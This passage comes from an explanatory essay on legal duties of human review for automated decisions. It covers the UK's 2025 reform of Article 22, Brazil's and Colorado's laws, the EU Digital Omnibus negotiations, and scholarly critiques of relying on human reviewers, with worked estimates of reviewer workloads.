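Investigations are slow, and companies contest many of the fines. CNIL received the complaint about Uber in 2020, and the Dutch authority decided on the deactivations six years later. Between 2018 and 2023, the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of its data protection cases. According to an analysis that PPC Land cites, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines has been annulled or is still being contested. Outside Europe, the lawsuit over Cigna's denials is still undecided.

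No authority can punish a breach of Article 14 of the AI Act yet, because its duties don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest. After that, fines for poor oversight can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Supervisors will also be able to examine a provider's design documents and a deployer's logs without waiting for a driver or a loan applicant to discover what went wrong.

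## How lawmakers delay, narrow or replace the duty

Legislatures can openly change a legal requirement for human review, while an organisation that turns the review into a formality may be breaking the law. The EU has so far mainly postponed the AI Act's oversight duties. The United Kingdom, Brazil and Colorado have changed the right to human review itself, and the EU may still loosen Article 22 of the GDPR.

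### The UK's switch from a ban to safeguards

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains. The old article had the same ban and exceptions as the EU's. The new articles allow most solely automated decisions:

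- Article 22A contains the definition that the ICO's draft guidance interprets, based on meaningful human involvement.
- Article 22B keeps a ban on such decisions if they use sensitive data, such as health records, with narrow exceptions. It also bans them if the organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime.
- Article 22C requires safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
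- Article 22D lets the government specify, in regulations, what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

A lender that could already rely on the contract exception gains little, because the old rules also required it to provide a person only on request. The reform matters more to organisations that had no exception, such as an employer that couldn't show that rejecting applicants automatically was necessary for a contract. That employer previously had to involve a person in every rejection. Now it can let software reject applicants and involve a person only when someone objects.

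The reform also gives organisations less reason to pretend that people make decisions when software does. Under the old rules, an employer without an exception could only stay within the law by claiming that its staff made the decisions, even if they just clicked through a list. It can now admit that the software decides. Some employers will probably still call their software decision support to avoid having to provide the safeguards.

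The law is less clear about the quality of the review people get when they object. Article 22C requires "human intervention", but the word "meaningful" appears only in the definition of a solely automated decision. An employer might give each objection a ten-second glance and claim to have complied. The better reading is that a right to contest a decision requires somebody who can change it, but Parliament could have made this explicit. The government could also use Article 22D to weaken the rules, by declaring that some fairly superficial involvement is meaningful.

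### How many reviewers contested cases need

The number of reviewers now depends on how many people object. If people contest 1% of 200,000 daily decisions and each review takes 20 minutes, the organisation has 2,000 cases and 667 hours of work a day, enough for about 95 reviewers working seven hours each. Reviewing all 200,000 decisions for four minutes each would take about 1,900 reviewers, 20 times as many.

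| Share of decisions contested | Cases per day | Reviewers needed at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 10 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 95 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 476 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 1,905 |

The saving disappears only if people contest a fifth of all decisions, which is unlikely where most decisions are favourable. If the system refuses 5% of applicants and only they object, they can contest at most 5% of decisions. Even a 1% share would mean that one in five refused applicants objected. Cigna expected only 5% of its patients to appeal. At that rate, 500 of the 10,000 people refused each day would object, and 24 reviewers could handle their cases.

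Reviewers will probably also do better on contested cases. An applicant who objects can show the reviewer where to look, for instance by pointing out that the software counted a student loan twice. Wrongly refused people probably also object more often than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong, and 300 of those applicants are among the 2,000 who object, so that 15% of contested refusals are wrong. Even weak reviewers, who correct 30% of errors and wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions, would fix 90 errors and add 17.

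But in this example 700 wrongly refused people never object, so even perfect reviewers couldn't help them. Some won't know they can object. Others won't have the time or confidence, or will have found a more expensive loan elsewhere. An organisation can also reduce its workload by making it hard to object, for example by hiding the form or asking for more documents. A low rate of objections is therefore weak evidence that people are satisfied. A sudden rise may be the first sign of a fault, and the organisation should then check similar cases in which nobody objected.

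### Brazil's review without a person

Brazil's 2018 general data protection law originally gave people the right to have "a natural person" review solely automated decisions that affected their interests. A presidential measure removed those words in December 2018, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision and Congress let the veto stand. People can still request a review under Article 20, but the law does not guarantee that a person will carry it out.

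The official reasons for the veto were mainly about cost. The government argued that human review of any automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It also predicted that banks would lend less, which would affect inflation and monetary policy.

The paragraph was more flexible than this suggests, because it would have left the details to the national data protection authority, which had to consider each organisation's type and size or the volume of data it processed. The authority might have exempted a small company, or let a large one focus review on its most serious decisions. The government could have waited for those rules before concluding that review was unaffordable.

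A lender can now answer a request for review by running the application through software again. The same model will normally give the same answer if the data hasn't changed. A different model may catch some errors but will miss those that both models make. The review is most useful if the applicant can correct the data first. Someone whose income the lender recorded wrongly may then get the loan without human help, but the review won't help someone whose unusual circumstances the software can't take into account.

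Brazil's Senate reconsidered the idea in December 2024, when it passed an AI bill that included a right to human review for people affected by high-risk systems.

### Colorado's "technically feasible" review

Colorado's 2024 AI act covered high-risk systems used for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Anyone who got an unfavourable decision was to receive an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal was not in the person's interest, for instance because a delay could endanger their life.

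This is one of the few laws that address infeasibility directly, but the word "technically" means that its exception, read literally, would seldom have applied. A lender with too many appeals has a staffing problem rather than a technical one. It could more plausibly use the exception if nobody could understand the system's output, but even then a person could usually set the output aside and decide the application from the original documents.

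The act never took effect in this form. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law appears to keep a right to meaningful human review of unfavourable decisions, but only as far as review is commercially reasonable. That would concede much more to companies than the earlier wording did, because a company could argue that review costs too much. At €40 an hour, a 20-minute review costs about €13. This is easy to justify for a mortgage or a job, but harder for a decision worth less than €13 to the company. The person affected may value the decision differently, so the outcome will depend on whose costs and benefits a court counts.

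### The EU's unfinished change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package on data law. (A companion proposal, now law, set the AI Act's new dates.) The article would have said that organisations may make solely automated decisions in three situations, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three situations were the same as today's exceptions, but the contract exception would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" (quoted in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026).

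Regulators can now object that automation isn't necessary if a person could do the job. The Commission's wording would have removed that objection. The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines interpret necessity narrowly, but they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist. Under the Commission's wording, a lender with a more ordinary workload could also have relied on the exception, though it would still have had to offer human intervention to anyone who asked.

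EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the change in its first draft of February 2026, and EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft*.

A weaker version of the change appeared two months later. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Cypriot presidency explained that several governments wanted to keep the prohibition and its "rights-based nature". The draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated on 21 May therefore restored the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and moved the point about contracts to recital 38. According to that recital, a controller may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human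 could also have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive.

In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) criticises the move because a recital can influence how courts and regulators read a law but doesn't bind them as an article does. A bank that automated its refusals relying on a recital would therefore be taking a legal risk that the Commission's wording would have removed. Barczentewicz also complains that the draft gives the European Data Protection Board responsibility for the criteria on profiling decisions under Article 22. This complaint is weak, since the GDPR has given the Board that task from the start and the draft mainly updates a cross-reference.

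The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The May draft is a good guide to the governments' thinking on Article 22, but they changed other parts before agreeing the October position. For example, the May draft had dropped an article on using personal data to develop AI, but the October position contains one, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

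Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members proposed to the package's privacy rules. Until the institutions agree, the current Article 22 still applies in full.

If the recital becomes law and courts follow it, an EU lender could plan human review for contested cases only, much as a UK lender can. The reform would help organisations less if they can't connect their decisions to a contract, because they would still need a specific law, explicit consent or a person involved in every decision.

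### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The governments that loosened these rules mostly wanted to reduce costs or legal uncertainty. Ben Green's study of 41 policies on government algorithms, which Crick cites, makes a different objection. The argument has five steps:

1. Governments justify using algorithms partly by requiring people to oversee them. Some of the 41 policies forbid solely automated decisions, some insist that officials can override the algorithm, and others demand "meaningful" human input.
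2. These rules protect people only if the overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Experiments suggest that they generally can't. People follow wrong advice, override good advice, and sometimes add biases of their own.
4. The rules nevertheless make flawed algorithms look safe. Agencies can adopt tools they would otherwise have trouble defending, and can blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.
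5. Agencies should therefore have to justify an algorithm before they use it, instead of relying on people to catch its errors afterwards.

Green would replace the duty with a two-stage process. The agency must first explain why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public then examines this justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after a democratic process approves it. Green would still allow human review where an agency can show that it helps.

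The experiments on heart sounds and hiring give the third step considerable support. But reviewers of default judgments did well with a tool that led them to the evidence, so the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency could present such a result as evidence.

The fourth step is harder to prove, since nobody can observe what an agency would have done without a human reviewer to cite. *State v. Loomis* (2016) offers some support. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from proprietary software when sentencing, partly because they could weigh it against other information. The court also required warnings about the score's limits, but it had no evidence that judges would discount the score correctly. In *Bridges*, by contrast, an officer's check of each facial recognition match did not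 satisfy the English court, so a human reviewer doesn't always make a system look legitimate, at least to a court that examines it closely.

The last step also assumes that institutions judge algorithms better than reviewers judge outputs. This is plausible because an agency can spend months testing one system, while a reviewer may have minutes for a case. But institutions also produce paperwork that changes nothing, as Knight Capital did when it assessed its trading controls. An agency that wants a system badly enough could write a persuasive justification that few members of the public would have the time or expertise to challenge.

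None of the reforms in the UK, Brazil or Colorado adopts Green's remedy. The UK reform is consistent with his doubt that routine review is worth requiring, but it doesn't make organisations seek public approval before they automate. Data protection law requires them to assess the risks of high-risk processing in advance, though they usually don't have to publish the assessment. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came closer to Green's remedy when it called for prior approval of high-risk systems.

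Canada's federal government already combines the two approaches. Its directive on automated decision-making requires departments to assess a system's impact before using it and to publish the result. Systems with a low or moderate impact may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision if the impact is high or very high. Departments can therefore reserve their reviewers for high-impact decisions. However, departments largely score their own systems, and a lower score means less work for them.

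### What people contribute besides catching errors

Green judges reviewers mainly by whether they improve decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine roles for a human, and correcting errors is just one of them. A human can also keep a service going when the system breaks down, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, treat the affected person with dignity, or take responsibility. A human can help users deal with the system, stand in for human values, or slow the process down. The ninth role is simply to keep a human in a job.

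This is a good reply to anyone who would abolish human review because reviewers make mistakes. A benefit claimant may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person, even one no more accurate than the software. It is a weaker defence of token review, because a reviewer with 1.26 seconds per case can't listen to the claimant or give genuine reasons. Token review still slows the process a little and keeps the reviewer employed, but few people would support an expensive legal duty for those reasons alone.

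Crootof and colleagues warn against simply giving people the tasks they seem to do well and machines the rest, because the combination can have weaknesses that neither has alone. They want lawmakers to state which role the human should play and then provide the conditions for it. For example, a law meant to have a reviewer catch errors should ensure time and independent evidence, while one meant to protect dignity should ensure a conversation. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people express their point of view, so it serves more than accuracy, but it doesn't require the controller to meet or call them.

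In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. Human decision-makers can also be biased and opaque, and Huq suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better. This right would roughly require a system to meet standards of accuracy and fairness. It would suit the 700 people in the lending example who never object, because they benefit automatically when the system improves, but it would do less for someone whose case differs from anything in the system's data.

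In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to challenge individual decisions. Governing a system as a whole can reduce its errors but never eliminates them. Somebody who loses a job or a home to a remaining error needs a way to correct it, even if the system is 99% accurate on average. Challenges can also expose a rule that is unfair to everyone it affects and that the organisation might have preferred not to examine.

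An organisation can both hear individual challenges and improve its systems. A lender can test its model, sample its decisions and still employ 95 people for contested cases. A legislature has to choose between the two only if it thinks organisations will do just one, and the choice should then depend on what is being decided. Someone whose social media post was wrongly blocked can usually wait for the platform to improve its filter, but someone facing eviction can't.

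### Distrust and accountability

Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence against human reviewers but reaches a different conclusion than Green does. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux argues that an institution should expect its overseers to fail, as democracies expect officials to fail, and build checks around them. Laux proposes six principles: overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide together, have limited powers, be answerable to courts, and work transparently.

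A lender could follow these principles by rotating staff between reviewing and other work, so that they don't tire or get used to agreeing with the system. It could have a separate team check a sample of the reviewers' decisions and publish the results. Applicants could take the lender to court if the review went wrong.

Suppose two reviewers decide together. Each catches 30% of errors and wrongly reverses 1% of correct decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can reverse a decision, they catch 51% of errors but also reverse about 2% of correct decisions. If both must agree, they catch only 9% of errors and make almost no wrongful reversals. Either rule doubles the work. As with automated checkers, the second reviewer adds less if both tend to make the same mistakes.

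Laux's approach of rotating and checking reviewers works best when the number of cases is manageable. It could make a real difference if 95 reviewers had 2,000 contested cases to handle, but if ten reviewers faced 200,000 decisions a day, it would only confirm that they don't have enough time.

In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, considered overall accountability more important than human reviewers.

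UK banking rules show how lawmakers might shift responsibility from reviewers to executives. Banks must name a senior manager for each important area, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. If an AI system wrongly refused thousands of loans, the person responsible would be an executive who could have hired more staff, limited the system or switched it off. This would avoid scapegoating a reviewer who had a few seconds per case.

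Holding executives accountable still doesn't give a refused applicant a review. The executive answers to the regulator, usually long after the decision and only if somebody discovers the problem. Executives may also protect themselves by adding reviewers whose main job is to produce records. The regulators' view makes sense for running a bank, but it can't replace the right to contest a decision, and UK banks must comply with Article 22C whatever the central bank prefers.

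### Slowing or forbidding what nobody can review

A legislature can also keep the duty and require organisations to automate no more than they can review. This puts the burden on those who benefit from the speed of automation. It would discourage companies from building a system first and then telling lawmakers that review is impossible.

Slowing a system down works only when it is slightly too fast for its reviewers, since the organisation can then spread out the work or hire one more person. Ten reviewers facing 200,000 decisions a day would need about 190 working days to get through a single day's cases. Without far more staff, a rule that made every case wait for review would effectively ban the system.

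A more practical version would delay only the harmful decisions. A lender could approve loans at once but hold each refusal for a week, tell the applicant the provisional result, and let them object before it became final. The number of reviews would stay close to the number of objections, and applicants could prevent the harm instead of seeking a remedy later. A delay suits loan refusals and account closures better than suspected fraud, where a criminal could use the extra week to empty an account. When fraud is suspected, a law could allow an immediate block and require a person to review it within hours.

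An outright ban is easiest to defend if an error would be irreversible or if nobody can show that the system is accurate. It is harder to defend if the system does better than the available people. Suppose a system makes 200,000 decisions a day and gets 2% wrong, while human staff would get 5% wrong. Banning the system would add 6,000 errors a day, as well as staff costs and longer waits for decisions. Supporters of a ban could reply that people can challenge a human's reasons more easily, or that the system's errors fall mostly on one group. Those are good arguments if they are true of the system in question, so a legislature would need evidence about each use.

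The AI Act already forbids some uses of AI however well people oversee them, including certain kinds of social scoring. Since February 2025, it has also banned AI assessments, based solely on profiling or personality traits, of the risk that a person will commit a crime. But this ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. A police force that relies on this exception still has to show that an officer made such an assessment and did more than sign off on the software's prediction.
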